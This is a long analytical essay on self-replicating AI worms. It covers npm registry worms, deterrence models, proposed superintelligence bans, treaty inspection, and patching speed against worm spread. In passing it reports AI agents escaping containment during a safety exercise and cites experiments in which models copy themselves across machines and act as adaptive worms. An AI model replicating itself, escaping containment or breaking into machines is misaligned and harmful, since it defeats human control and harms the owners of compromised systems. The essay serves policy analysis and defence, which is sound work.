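In a preliminary count that relied on an AI model, Halstead and Righetti found about four elite exploits in real attacks between 2020 and 2024, and about five in 2025 alone, which could mean the shortage is easing. States, surveillance companies and one prize-winning researcher were behind these exploits, so the exploits had not yet reached ordinary criminals.

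Broader measures are mixed. *Are Cyber Defenders Winning?* (Healey and Jain, 2025) compiles statistics from security companies and finds that attacks were becoming harder to carry out but the harm from them was not falling. Among the improvements, organizations now detect and remove intruders in about a dozen days, down from more than 400 in 2011, according to Mandiant, a company that investigates break-ins. If a worm spread at the same rate in both periods, that change alone would cut its R by a factor of more than 30. Software has also improved, with the share of tested applications that have none of the ten most critical kinds of web flaw rising from 32% in 2020 to 52% in 2025.

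Yet companies report 6.5 times as many incidents per quarter as they did in 2008. The largest firms have become a third less likely to suffer one and small businesses twice as likely, which suggests that hardening has mostly protected those who can afford it. Attackers took an average of 63 days to exploit a newly disclosed flaw in 2018 and only five in 2023. Healey and Jain suggest that faster patching is forcing attackers to hurry, but the change also gives attackers more time to break into a company that needs a month to install a patch. All these figures predate the AI models of 2026.

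Worms have returned in the public registries where programmers download packages, the ready-made pieces of code from which they build much of their software. In September 2025 a worm named Shai-Hulud began spreading through npm, the largest registry for the JavaScript language. According to the internet security company Akamai, the worm stole the digital key that lets a developer publish on npm, found every package that the key could change, and republished each one with a copy of itself inside. The next developer to install one of those packages could lose their key in the same way. CyberScoop reported that a second wave that November infected almost 500 packages and exposed more than 26,000 code repositories in less than 24 hours.

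The outbreaks continued in 2026. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that a variant called ChainDrop started from one maintainer's account in August and spread to more than 430 packages. TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* gives a higher count. The two billion monthly installs measure the packages' popularity, not the number of machines infected. In October, *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* (Trent, 2026) said that such attacks had gone from novel to ordinary within the year. Under Johansmeyer's rule, an attack counts only if somebody publishes a damage figure above $800 million, so the list could show a quiet year in 2026 even though worms were spreading every few months.

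These worms go around the changes of 2003 and 2004, so they do not show that those changes have stopped working. A patch does not help when the worm arrives inside software that the developer chose to install. In that respect a poisoned package resembles an email attachment in 2000. The registry's checks have not been enough either. ChainDrop's packages carried a valid signature showing that the project's usual automated system had built them, because the attackers had put their code into the project itself. A wave in May 2026 began without a stolen key, according to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reported that in September npm's malware scanning missed a Shai-Hulud payload in four new releases, although researchers had already documented that payload.

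Attackers also need less skill here than they do for worms that break into Windows. The source code of one version is public, and Unit 42 warns that any competent attacker can now repeat the attack. Conditions are again close to those before 2005, when individuals could start large outbreaks without a state's resources.

The remedy could also be similar. Microsoft was able to protect most Windows users in 2004 because it controlled the default settings, and it now owns GitHub, which runs npm. It could, for example, hold every new release for a day while scanners examine it, although urgent security fixes would need a way around the delay. Microsoft's first large change came four years after Melissa, and Shai-Hulud appeared only in September 2025, so it is too early to tell whether registry worms will fade in the same way.

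## Whom bans and prosecution can stop

Registry worms have again put large outbreaks within the reach of individuals, and an individual, unlike a state, can go to prison. Punishing people who release a worm is the late form of prohibition. It works mainly by deterrence, which means that somebody who could commit the crime decides that the likely punishment outweighs the gain. In the simplest model, that happens when

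p × S > G

where p is the chance of punishment, S is its severity, and G is the gain, measured in the same unit as S. Suppose a hacker hopes to make $50,000 from a worm and thinks of a prison sentence as a loss of $2 million. If the chance of conviction is 1%, the expected punishment is $20,000 and the worm looks worth the risk. At 5%, the expected punishment is $100,000 and it doesn't. In this model a sentence five times as harsh would work as well as the higher conviction rate, but criminologists have generally found that people respond more to the chance of getting caught than to the length of the sentence.

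The threat of prosecution works only if the police can identify the culprit, a court can reach them, and the culprit expected the harm.

The police have caught some worm authors. An American court sent Melissa's author to prison for 20 months, and a German court gave the teenager who wrote Sasser a suspended sentence. ILOVEYOU's author went free because the Philippines had no law against releasing it. Halstead and Righetti list four of the 17 major worms as having no known author, which leaves nobody to charge. Even Russia, usually a safe haven, arrested the DarkSide group after an attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, caused a diplomatic incident. American prosecutors have charged a North Korean programmer over WannaCry and six Russian intelligence officers over NotPetya, but neither government is likely to hand anyone over.

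Worm authors also misjudge what their worms will do. Melissa may have been an accident, and one theory is that WannaCry leaked before it was ready. NotPetya damaged companies in Russia itself, and Halstead and Righetti think a substantial part of its cost may have been unintended. The threat of punishment does little to prevent unforeseen harm, except by making people wary of worms in general. Adaptive worms make the problem worse because their authors don't choose the attacks.

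### Why criminal gangs hold back

Conficker is the clearest case in which fear of the consequences seems to have limited a worm's damage. The worm spread much further than the Ukrainian gang behind it intended and drew attention from security researchers worldwide. According to an account that Halstead and Righetti cite, it became "too hot to use", which would explain why the gang never launched a major attack with it.

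The fear took effect only after the release, so it limited what the gang did with the infected machines but not how many there were. It was probably not the only reason the gang held back. Researchers registered many of the web addresses from which the worm was set to download instructions, which made the machines harder and riskier to use. The gang could hold back only because Conficker needed instructions from them. A replicating AI that carried its own instructions would continue even if its author had second thoughts.

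Other gangs seem to have held back before releasing anything. Some were very likely capable of launching a destructive worm between 1998 and 2008, but Halstead and Righetti know of no criminal group that designed one to damage as many systems as possible. A worm brings international pressure, and if it infects computers in the country that shelters the gang, the government there has a reason to stop tolerating the gang. The ransomware group BlackMatter avoids attacking certain sectors because it fears such consequences. These consequences may therefore deter even gangs that foreign police cannot reach, although low profits from worms would also explain part of their restraint.

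The threat of prosecution works on people who run a business. The people who wrote ILOVEYOU and Sasser may have wanted to prove their skill. For someone with that motive, the attention that frightened the Conficker gang is part of the reward, and a longer prison sentence may even make the feat more impressive.

### How numbers weaken deterrence

Deterrence has to succeed with every capable person to prevent all releases. Let N be the number of people or groups able to release a worm, and q the chance that any one of them does so in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance of at least one release in that year is

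1 − (1 − q)^N

| Capable actors (N) | Yearly chance for each (q) | Chance of at least one release | Expected releases per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 1% | 99.996% | 10 |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 99.3% | 5 |
| 5 | 1% | 4.9% | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.5% | 2.5% | 0.025 |

Halving q almost halves the chance that a worm appears when there are five capable actors, but barely changes it when there are a thousand. To bring the chance below 50% in the second case, the law would have to push q below 0.07%, which means preventing about 93% of the releases that would otherwise happen.

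The expected number of releases falls by half in both cases, but a drop from ten a year to five helps little if a single release can spread around the world.

Prohibition therefore works best while few people are capable, though the risk still adds up over time. With five actors and a q of 1%, the chance of at least one release within ten years is about 39%, and halving q lowers it to 22%. These figures assume that actors decide independently, which is too simple, because a widely reported conviction could frighten many people at once and a published toolkit could tempt many.

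AI could raise N quickly. Halstead and Righetti consider a scenario in which AI lets a quarter of individual professional hackers write elite exploits with three months of full-time work. Their survey suggests there are 10,000 to 100,000 such hackers, so 2,500 to 25,000 people would gain the ability that mattered most for WannaCry. Prosecutors would then face numbers more like those in the upper half of the table.

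### Who would release a worm if they could

The survey also asked how willing different kinds of attackers would be to launch a data-damaging worm (one that encrypts, wipes or corrupts files). Each figure below is the chance that at least one member of the group would be willing to do so in a given year if they were able.

| Group | Halstead and Righetti | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
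| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Individual hobbyists | 99% | 90% | 99% |
| Individual professionals | 85% | 85% | 99% |
| Teams of 10 experienced hackers | 4% | 60% | 90% |
| Teams of 100 state-level hackers | 4% | 57% | 18% |
| Teams of 1,000 state-level hackers | 3% | 35% | 5% |

The high figures for individuals are compatible with the law already deterring nearly all hackers from releasing a worm. If each of a million hobbyists has a yearly chance of only about one in 217,000 of being willing, there is a 99% chance that at least one is. To lower that 99% to 50%, the law would have to dissuade about 85% of the few it does not already deter, and these are presumably the people who care least about prison.

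The estimates differ most for teams of ten, which include criminal gangs, industrial spies and terrorist groups. Halstead and Righetti chose 4% because gangs and spies have strong reasons not to damage a whole country, and no gang is known to have tried, even when worms were easier to write. They are less sure about terrorists, though no terrorist group has launched a major worm either. If the superforecasters' 90% is closer to the truth, deterrence restrains organized groups much less than the Conficker case suggests.

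The estimates for states rest on even less evidence. The only attack by a top-level state in 26 years was NotPetya, which implies a rate of about 4% a year. The estimates are slightly lower, partly because Russia's own losses from the attack may have made it more cautious.

Only four experts and thirteen superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) answered these questions. One changed answer could noticeably move the expert median, and individual estimates for every group ranged from close to 0% to more than 60%. The respondents could not compare their reasons, so it is hard to tell whether they disagreed about the attackers or about what the question meant. They were also judging worms that destroy data, and someone who would never wipe a hospital's files might still release an AI that only copies itself, out of curiosity.

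### What current proposals would forbid

Scientists made the best-known attempt to define the early form of prohibition, a ban on building. In March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers meeting in Beijing agreed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Copying included making exact copies and creating new systems of similar or greater ability. Their red line applies to the ability itself, so a system could cross it without ever making a copy. In September 2025, more than 200 public figures backed a Global Call for AI Red Lines, urging governments to agree on verifiable limits by the end of 2026. The call gave unauthorized self-replication as one example.

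AI companies used to have their own thresholds. Google DeepMind's first safety framework, from May 2024, included one for a model that could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware, but the company left it out of the next version. OpenAI and Anthropic have also relaxed their policies, and OpenAI now lists replication only as a subject for research. Companies can drop a voluntary threshold whenever they want, which is one reason to put the limit into law.

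Two bills from September 2026 would do something close to that, although they target superintelligence, meaning AI that people could no longer control. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) links both bills to growing fears of AI escaping human control.

The American bill comes from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first definition also covers AI that somebody could easily modify to reach that level. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set safety rules. Individuals who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty".

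The bill would also ban systems far less capable than superintelligence. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any one of six "precursor" characteristics, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical analysis. One is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and another is the ability to get around restrictions to hack into computers. The sponsors' summary does not mention replication, but a ban on hacking ability would cover many of the models that could run an adaptive worm, along with much else. The sponsors have said that today's models can hack into computers and automate research, so Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw AI that leading companies have already built. That may be an advantage for people who want a pause.

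In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill that the campaign group ControlAI had written. Sobel told Parliament that superintelligent AI would be able to replicate itself and resist attempts to shut it down, according to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Yet the draft text, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, does not include replication among its four "precursor skills", which are attacking computer systems, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as weapons.

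Two of these matter a great deal for replication, since an AI can get into a new machine by breaking in or by paying. The draft covers AI that can independently gain unauthorized access to computers, and AI that can independently obtain enough money to buy infrastructure. Under the draft, an AI still acts independently if a person's role is nominal or consists of providing access or resources at the AI's direction. This would include a system that talked somebody into renting a server for it. Under a looser definition, its makers could say that it had human help. Ministers could add replication to the list by regulation, with Parliament's approval.

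The draft would make it a crime to develop superintelligence, or help develop it, intentionally or with reckless disregard for the risk. Work designed to significantly improve a precursor skill would count as helping. The maximum penalty would be life imprisonment for individuals and, for companies, £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. After a conviction, the court would have to order the destruction of the model weights and any copies, except what it needed as evidence.

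Both bills are unlikely to pass. Private members' bills like Sobel's very rarely become law, and Out-Law expected the American one to fail because it conflicts with the Trump administration's support for AI development. Casar now wants a "skinny bill" in the next Congress against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI, and thinks it might attract Republicans. Such a law could fail to cover replication at all, because a program can copy itself without improving.

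At least one American bill mentions self-replication, but it would not ban anything. Representative Brad Sherman's AI Research and Threat Assessment Act would fund research at the National Institute of Standards and Technology on how to monitor AI systems for self-replication and prevent it, according to his House office. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have the same institute publish guidelines for deploying AI agents safely, but Common Dreams notes that these would be voluntary.

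### The case for acting before release

A ban on building has a large advantage over a ban on release because it applies to people the law can easily find. Few companies can train the strongest models, so N is small and each company that complies noticeably changes the odds. These companies have public addresses and assets to lose, and they know from their own tests what their models can do. They meet all the conditions that so many worm authors fail. ControlAI's draft adds to the pressure. It makes individuals liable for a company's offense if they share responsibility for it, and it directs courts to consider whether the accused ignored warnings or test results.

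A ban on building also covers accidents. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that when Sanders and Casar announced their bill, they cited the Hugging Face break-in, in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise. Nobody had released those agents on purpose, so a law against deliberate release would not have covered them.

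However, the law has to identify a dangerous system early. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* criticizes proposals to ban any AI that could lead to human extinction, because a court could apply that standard with confidence only after the disaster. The article recommends clear thresholds for risky earlier stages, and points out that nuclear treaties succeeded by banning concrete precursors. It also recommends strict liability, under which prosecutors or regulators need not prove intent.

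Replication would be an easier threshold to test than superintelligence. Researchers can check for it in an afternoon on two isolated machines, using the standard that Pan and colleagues set for a working copy. Predicting whether a model could overthrow a government is much harder.

### Models that are already public

Anyone can already download the open-weight models used in the Palisade and Toronto experiments, so any such test would come too late for them. The American bill would ban possessing a forbidden system as well as making one, but enforcing the ban on possession would mean finding copies on private hard drives worldwide. The British draft's destruction orders have the same weakness, because copies have to be found before they can be destroyed.

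A supporter of the ban can reply that it would still stop the next generation of open-weight models. Today's models can take over poorly defended machines, and future models may be able to take over well-defended ones. If new releases stopped, defenders could keep improving their security while the attackers' models stayed the same. This is the best argument for a ban imposed after the first capable models are public.

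A ban works only if model weights are the main thing holding replicators back. But in Anthropic's device experiments, small models improved at the setup task when earlier copies left them notes. Better agent software could similarly improve an old model, and people can also retrain open-weight models at a small fraction of the original cost. A ban would therefore slow attackers' progress without stopping it. It would also need to cover the countries that produce the strongest open-weight models, and several of the models in these experiments are Chinese.

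### Abilities that replication shares with ordinary work

Most of the abilities an AI needs to replicate itself are ones that software companies want in their products. In Palisade's tests, the steps at which Claude improved most were moving a very large file and starting a model, both routine work for a system administrator. Even hacking ability helps a company find flaws in its own programs.

ControlAI's draft tries to deal with this overlap by requiring developers to filter their training data, avoid rewarding the precursor skills during training, and manage other capabilities that are likely to improve those skills indirectly. General programming ability is one such capability, and improving it is one of the main aims of commercial AI development. This last requirement could therefore restrict almost every new model or very little, depending on how strictly regulators apply it. The draft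 says the burden on developers must be proportionate to the risk, which largely leaves it to ministers to decide how strict to be.

A narrower law could forbid an act instead of an ability, for example by prohibiting anyone from equipping and instructing an AI to copy itself onto machines outside a closed test network. Programming assistants and research like the Toronto team's would remain legal. However, a model with the ability to copy itself could still escape by accident or without being instructed to. Legislators would have to choose between a ban that covers accidents but restricts many useful models and one that spares those models but mostly catches deliberate offenders. The better choice depends partly on whether the greater danger is a person with bad intentions or a laboratory with a misconfigured network.

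### States, treaties and inspection

States are among the most capable attackers, and laws often exempt them. The EU's AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes. A similar exemption would leave a serious gap in a ban on replicating AI. The NSA built EternalBlue for its own use and lost control of it, and a state's replicator could leak too. ControlAI's draft avoids this gap within Britain because its prohibitions bind the Crown (the government), but it has no force over foreign intelligence services.

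Both bills would therefore commit their governments to seeking an international ban. Sobel argued in PoliticsHome that superintelligent AI would be no use as a weapon because it would threaten the country that built it as much as any other. If governments believed that, they would have a selfish reason to obey a treaty. NotPetya offers some support, because Russia has launched no worm on that scale since its own companies suffered. However, Russia released NotPetya believing that the damage would stay mostly in Ukraine. A government that thinks it can control a replicator will not see the treaty as in its interest.

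Countries would also want to check that others were complying. Training a frontier model takes a large data center with enormous amounts of power and chips, which inspectors could plausibly find. Building a replicator from a public model takes much less. Palisade's larger model needed only two data-center chips, and no inspector could pick out a rental that small from millions of ordinary ones. A treaty could limit how strong new models become, but inspectors could hardly verify that nobody was turning existing ones into worms. The comparison with nuclear weapons fails on this point because public models, unlike enriched uranium, can be downloaded.

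### What a ban can do after someone breaks it

Since punishment cannot deter an escaped model, the law has to target the company that trained it, but the bills would do less to restrain companies than their penalties suggest. The main offenses in ControlAI's draft concern developing, deploying or operating superintelligence. A company that let a model short of superintelligence escape through a badly configured test network might not have committed any of them, even if the model then began to replicate. A law that required companies to contain capable models and penalized carelessness would address that risk more directly.

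Sobel has also supported a proposal for an emergency "kill switch". ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes superintelligence partly as AI that can escape human oversight. Such a switch cannot shut down copies on other people's machines, so the authorities would have to use it at the first sign of an escape.

A ban affects what law-abiding people build, even though others will ignore it. If replication were legal and convenient, a software company might sell an agent that moves itself to the cheapest server and starts more copies when work piles up. Competitors would offer the same feature, and their engineers would make it reliable. Anyone, including criminals, could then adapt these well-tested products instead of writing their own packing and launching tools, as the Toronto team had to do for its worm.

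If self-replicating AI were illegal, investors and large customers would have good reason to avoid it, and most engineers would work on something else. No country has tried such a ban, so the size of this effect is a guess, but it would not depend on everyone obeying. A ban would also help defenders detect replication. On a network where no legitimate program copies AI models between machines, a very large transfer followed by a model starting up is a clear reason to raise the alarm.

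## Finding, writing and installing patches faster than a worm spreads

Bans and the threat of prison do not repair the flaws that let a replicator into a machine. To close a flaw, somebody has to discover it, a programmer has to write a patch, the software's maker has to test and release it, and the owner of each machine has to install it. AI has greatly sped up discovery and made patches quicker to write. Installation is usually the slowest step, and AI has changed it least.

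### From discovery to release

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, reports that researchers found several PHP bugs in 2024 but could not turn them into attacks, so nobody fixed them. In 2026, a team at the security company Calif used AI to build working exploits for two flaws, called PHP2Shell, that had been in the code for more than a decade. The PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, spent months privately giving patches to the largest web hosts, then released them to everyone else on October 21.

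*Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) dates a surge in disclosed software flaws to April 2026, when Anthropic introduced its model Claude Mythos Preview. By November 13, more than 100,000 flaws had been disclosed in 2026, over double the total for 2025. Microsoft fixed a then-record 622 in its July release. In November it fixed more than 1,200, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026), a republished Reuters report.

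It matters a great deal whether the supply of flaws will run out. Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, model the search for flaws in one piece of software as

new flaws found in week t = C × t^(−α)

where C is roughly the number found in the first week and α measures how quickly the search dries up. For people who hunt flaws for a reward, they estimate a C of about 6 and an α of about 0.4. With those values the hunters find about 97 flaws in the first year, 55 in the second and still 26 in the tenth. Fuzzers, simple programs that feed random input to software until it crashes, have an α between 2 and 4 and find almost nothing new after a few months.

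An AI that is only faster than people raises C, so defenders face a surge of flaws that later subsides, whereas a more inventive AI lowers α, and the flaws keep coming for years. Hendrix and Faler report that Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, saw signs in November that the surge of AI-prompted patches had peaked. That would be good news for defenders, but it concerns one project over a few months, and a stronger model could restart the search.

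Writing the patch rarely causes the delay. In the data that Lohn and Jackson use, 78% of patches existed before the public learned of the flaw, and their fitted curve implies that half of the rest were ready within about ten days. Stenberg (2026), who maintains curl, a file-transfer program with billions of installations, explains in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* that somebody has to spend hours to days working out whether each report describes a real security flaw. The fix is usually quick. AI-generated reports are easy to produce and rarely include a fix.

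When a patch is released depends on the maker's schedule. Canonical, which makes Ubuntu Linux, moved its stable releases to a two-week update cycle because AI was finding so many bugs, according to Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026). A flaw in a shared component takes longer to patch because every product that contains the component needs its own new release. This happened in 2021 with Log4Shell, a flaw in the widely used logging code Log4j. *Advanced Vulnerability Scanning for Open Source Software* (2026) found that some projects released a fix within a day or two. Most of the projects it studied moved to a fully repaired version of Log4j only after the middle of 2022, although by then the remaining flaws were less severe.

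### How long installation takes

Halstead and Righetti collected most of the older figures on patch installation. The two most recent rows below come from the security company Qualys, which analyzed more than a billion repair records for Verizon's annual report on data breaches (Abbasi, 2026, *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*).

| Period | Software | Machines patched |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2008–2014 | Various programs | 50% after about 100 days (15 to 268, depending on the program) |
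| 2020 | Windows 10 | 90% after a week |
| 2021 | Windows | 80–90% after a month |
| 2021 | Microsoft Exchange mail servers | 80% after 10 days, more than 92% after 23 |
| 2024 | Flaws known to be under attack | 73% after 28 days |
| 2025 | Flaws known to be under attack | 65% after 28 days |

Patching clearly became faster after 2014, though perhaps by less than the table suggests. Attackers were already breaking into Exchange servers when the patch came out, so server owners had an unusually strong reason to hurry. The two Windows figures do not match well. Qualys also counts from a later date than the others, the day that CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, lists a flaw as under attack.

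The setback in 2025 came from a rise in the number of cases in which a machine had one of the listed flaws, from 296 million to 527 million in a year. Companies closed more of them than ever, and the median time to close one stayed at nine days, but about 184 million were still open after four weeks. About 9% had no prospect of repair in the near term, given how companies were working. The Verizon data predate the surge in AI-assisted flaw-finding, as Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) points out, so the 2026 figures could well be worse.

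Verizon's headline figure is much higher than nine days. According to CyberScoop, the median time to fully patch a listed flaw was 43 days in 2025, up from 32 the year before, and the organizations studied had fully fixed only 26% of such flaws, down from 38%. The two medians probably differ because the nine-day figure counts each repair separately, while the 43-day figure counts a flaw as patched only once every affected machine is fixed. A company that patches 95 servers in nine days and the last five in six weeks would do well on the first measure and badly on the second, and a worm could still get in through any of those five until it was patched.

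The objection that AI may spread faster than people can patch combines three separate worries. Copies may multiply faster, attackers may produce exploits sooner, and a worm may have several ways into each machine at once.

### If copies multiply faster

A worm that doubles every d days grows from one copy to 2^(t/d) copies after t days, while it can reach plenty of vulnerable machines. It needs about 20 doublings to reach a million copies. Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry doubled about every 1.2 hours in 2017. At that rate, one copy becomes a million in about a day.

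| Doubling time | Copies after 10 days | Copies after 43 days | Time to a million copies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2 hours | Every machine within reach | Every machine within reach | 1 day |
| 1 day | About 1,000 | Every machine within reach | 20 days |
| 3 days | 10 | About 21,000 | 60 days |
| 7 days | 3 | 71 | 140 days |

A patch helps against a worm like WannaCry only if the owner has installed it beforehand, because no company that starts patching after the worm appears can expect to finish in time. This was already true long before AI, when the Slammer worm of 2003 reached 75,000 machines in ten minutes. *Peer to Peer Networks for Defense Against Internet Worms* roughly reproduces that speed with a model in which infections double in under 30 seconds.

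WannaCry's doubling time of 1.2 hours is a rough estimate. The worm infected about 230,000 machines in the seven hours before it stopped, but a single copy doubling every 1.2 hours would have produced only about 57. It could have started from about 4,000 machines, since an attacker can launch a worm from many places, or it could have spread faster at first.

WannaCry stopped spreading because its design accidentally allowed for a kill switch. *Modeling Self-Propagating Malware with Epidemiological Models* (Chernikova, Gozzi and colleagues, 2022) explains that each copy first tried to contact a web address. If the address answered, the copy shut down, and otherwise it encrypted the computer's files and looked for more victims. Nobody owned the address until a security researcher registered it. Defenders cannot plan on the next worm having such a switch. Halstead and Righetti calculate that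 if WannaCry had kept spreading at a constant rate, with no machine patched, it could have infected about 400 million machines in another 13 hours. They consider this too high, because owners would have disconnected their machines and the worm would have slowed down as it ran out of new targets.

If the worm took three days to double, defenders would have a real chance of patching machines faster than it spread. If owners responded as quickly as they did with Exchange, four fifths of the vulnerable machines would be safe by the time the worm had made ten copies. However, the worm starts spreading at the first infection, so if nobody notices it for a month, there will be a thousand copies when the response begins.

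Adaptive worms have so far been slow. The worm in Toronto took five days to spread from one machine to half of a 33-machine network, or a little over a day per doubling, and Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator on small models to need days. The speeds of WannaCry and Slammer come from real outbreaks, but the three-day estimate is extrapolated from laboratory tests and could be too high or too low. Real targets are harder to find and break into, which would slow a worm down. But the Palisade agents took only about 54 minutes per jump when given a known target with suitable hardware. If every copy kept up that pace, a worm would reach a million machines in 18 hours, faster than WannaCry. Adaptive worms are slow mostly because they have to search for usable targets and because the model takes time to run, and better models and chips would shorten both steps.

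### If attackers produce exploits sooner

A slow-spreading worm is still dangerous if it starts before anyone can patch. Mandiant tracks the average time from a patch's release to the first attack on the flaw it fixes. That average fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. A negative number means that, on average, attacks began before the patch came out.

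Patching can still come in time. The average covers only flaws that somebody attacked, and most flaws are never attacked. A director at the security company VulnCheck told Reuters that attackers were known to have exploited 1,363 of the flaws disclosed in 2026, or about 1.4%. A few zero-days that spies used for months can also pull an average below zero. And the first attack usually comes from one group with a few targets. In 2025, at least two groups exploited flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint software before the patches came out, and three more did so afterwards. An owner who patched on the first day would still have been safe from the latecomers, who are the more typical threat to an ordinary company.

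PHP2Shell followed a similar course. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to October 17, four days before the public release, and reports mass activity soon after. But the wave of hacked websites that many experts expected did not come. Whittaker credits much of this to the secret head start for large hosts, and some to luck, since the flaws were hard to exploit.

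Such secrecy may become harder to keep. Open-source programmers work in public, so a puzzling change to the code can reveal a flaw before the official notice. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn such clues into working exploits. The released patch is an even better clue because it shows exactly which lines were wrong. The Toronto worm already did something similar with published notices of new flaws.

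Lohn and Jackson's model suggests how much faster exploit-writing would harm defenders. At the speed of exploit-writing in their data, the share of machines that were both unpatched and vulnerable to a finished exploit peaked 55 days after disclosure, at 41%. If exploits appear at once, every unpatched machine is exposed from the first day. At the patch installation rate in their data from 2008 to 2014, 81% of machines would still be exposed a month after the patch. At the rate at which Exchange servers were patched in 2021, less than 8% would be. Instant exploits are therefore much more dangerous for software that owners patch slowly than for software that updates itself.

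### If a worm has several ways in

Patching needn't reach every machine to stop an outbreak. Suppose a worm has an R of 4 on a network where nobody has patched anything. If a share p of the machines is then protected, that share of its attempts fails and R drops to 4 × (1 − p). The outbreak dies out when this is below 1, so p has to exceed

1 − 1/R

which is 75% for an R of 4. With 90% of machines patched, R is only 0.4, and an ordinary worm with a single exploit gets nowhere.

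An adaptive worm can look for another flaw when one is patched. Suppose it can use five flaws, and owners have patched each one on 90% of machines. If the missing patches are distributed independently across machines, only 0.9⁵, or 59%, of machines are protected against all five. That is well below the 75% needed to stop the worm, so R is about 1.6 and the worm spreads.

To stop the worm, owners would need to install each of the five patches on 94.4% of machines. If it could use twenty flaws, they would need to install each patch on 98.6%. Owners of the Exchange servers hurried to patch them during an attack, but had patched only a little over 92% after 23 days.

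The result depends heavily on whether the same machines miss every patch.

| Where the missing patches are | Machines protected against all five flaws | R |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same 10% of machines lack all five | 90% | 0.4 |
| Gaps fall independently | 59% | 1.6 |
| No machine lacks more than one | 50% | 2 |

Real networks probably lie between the top two rows. A neglected computer tends to miss every patch, while one with automatic updates gets nearly all of them. But those updates often cover only the operating system. If one team looks after the mail server, another the printers and nobody the cameras, the missing patches are closer to independent. Stolen passwords are another way in, and no patch will close it.

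The formula also assumes random mixing, where every machine is equally likely to attack any other. Chernikova and colleagues think this is reasonable within a small section of a network, where a machine can scan all its neighbors, but not across a larger network. For example, a company that has protected 800 of its 1,000 computers is above the threshold, at 80%. But suppose 150 of the 200 unprotected computers are in one factory, which has 200 computers that mostly connect to each other. Only a quarter of the factory's computers are protected, so R there is 3 and the worm can take over the factory.

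The structure of a network can also help defenders. In the more general version of the model, the threshold depends on a number called the leading eigenvalue, which grows with the number of connections between machines and especially with the presence of heavily connected hubs. Protecting the hubs first therefore achieves more than protecting the same number of machines at random. Cutting connections also lowers the eigenvalue, without any patching. If every machine can reach exactly 200 others, the eigenvalue is 200, and cutting each machine's connections to 20 reduces it to 20.

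The formulas in this argument are standard, but the inputs are guesses. Nobody has measured R for an adaptive worm, or how many usable flaws a typical office computer has at any moment. Still, this worry deserves the most attention of the three, because patching that is good enough to stop ordinary worms can fail against an adaptive one with no visible warning.

### Automating the repair

Defenders can use AI too. DARPA, an American defense research agency, tested this in its AI Cyber Challenge, where seven automated systems had to find and repair software flaws without human help. According to DARPA, the systems found 54 of the flaws planted by the organizers in the August 2025 final and repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and produced patches for 11.

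Company tools followed within months. In October 2025, Google DeepMind announced that its CodeMender agent had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects over six months, with human researchers checking each one first. OpenAI announced its Aardvark agent the same month and reported that it had found 92% of the known and planted flaws in a set of test projects. Aardvark also proposes patches for a person to approve, but the 92% figure covers only finding flaws. The models behind these tools have since improved a great deal.

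More recent work gives a reason to keep the human check. *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (Bressers, 2026) is an October interview in which Hoodlet, a security researcher, discusses a study of AI-written patches. A patch that doesn't work may be worse than none, because it leaves machines vulnerable while their owners believe the flaw is fixed. An AI could test a patch by attacking the repaired program, which is a better check than reading the code, but this can only rule out the attacks it tries.

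Lohn and Jackson found that eliminating the delay in writing patches barely changed the share of exploitable machines, because most patches already exist when the public learns of a flaw. Installing patches five times faster helped much more, even if attackers had exploits immediately. At their slow baseline, this would cut the share of machines still exposed after a month from 81% to 35%.

AI can also remove flaws before a program is released, so users don't have to install patches for them. Halstead and Righetti expect defenders to start benefiting about 6 to 12 months after such tools arrive, as checked software replaces older versions. Until then, they expect the risk from worms to rise, particularly in the first two weeks to three months, because attackers can use new exploits immediately while patches take time to install. Both periods are their judgments, not measurements.

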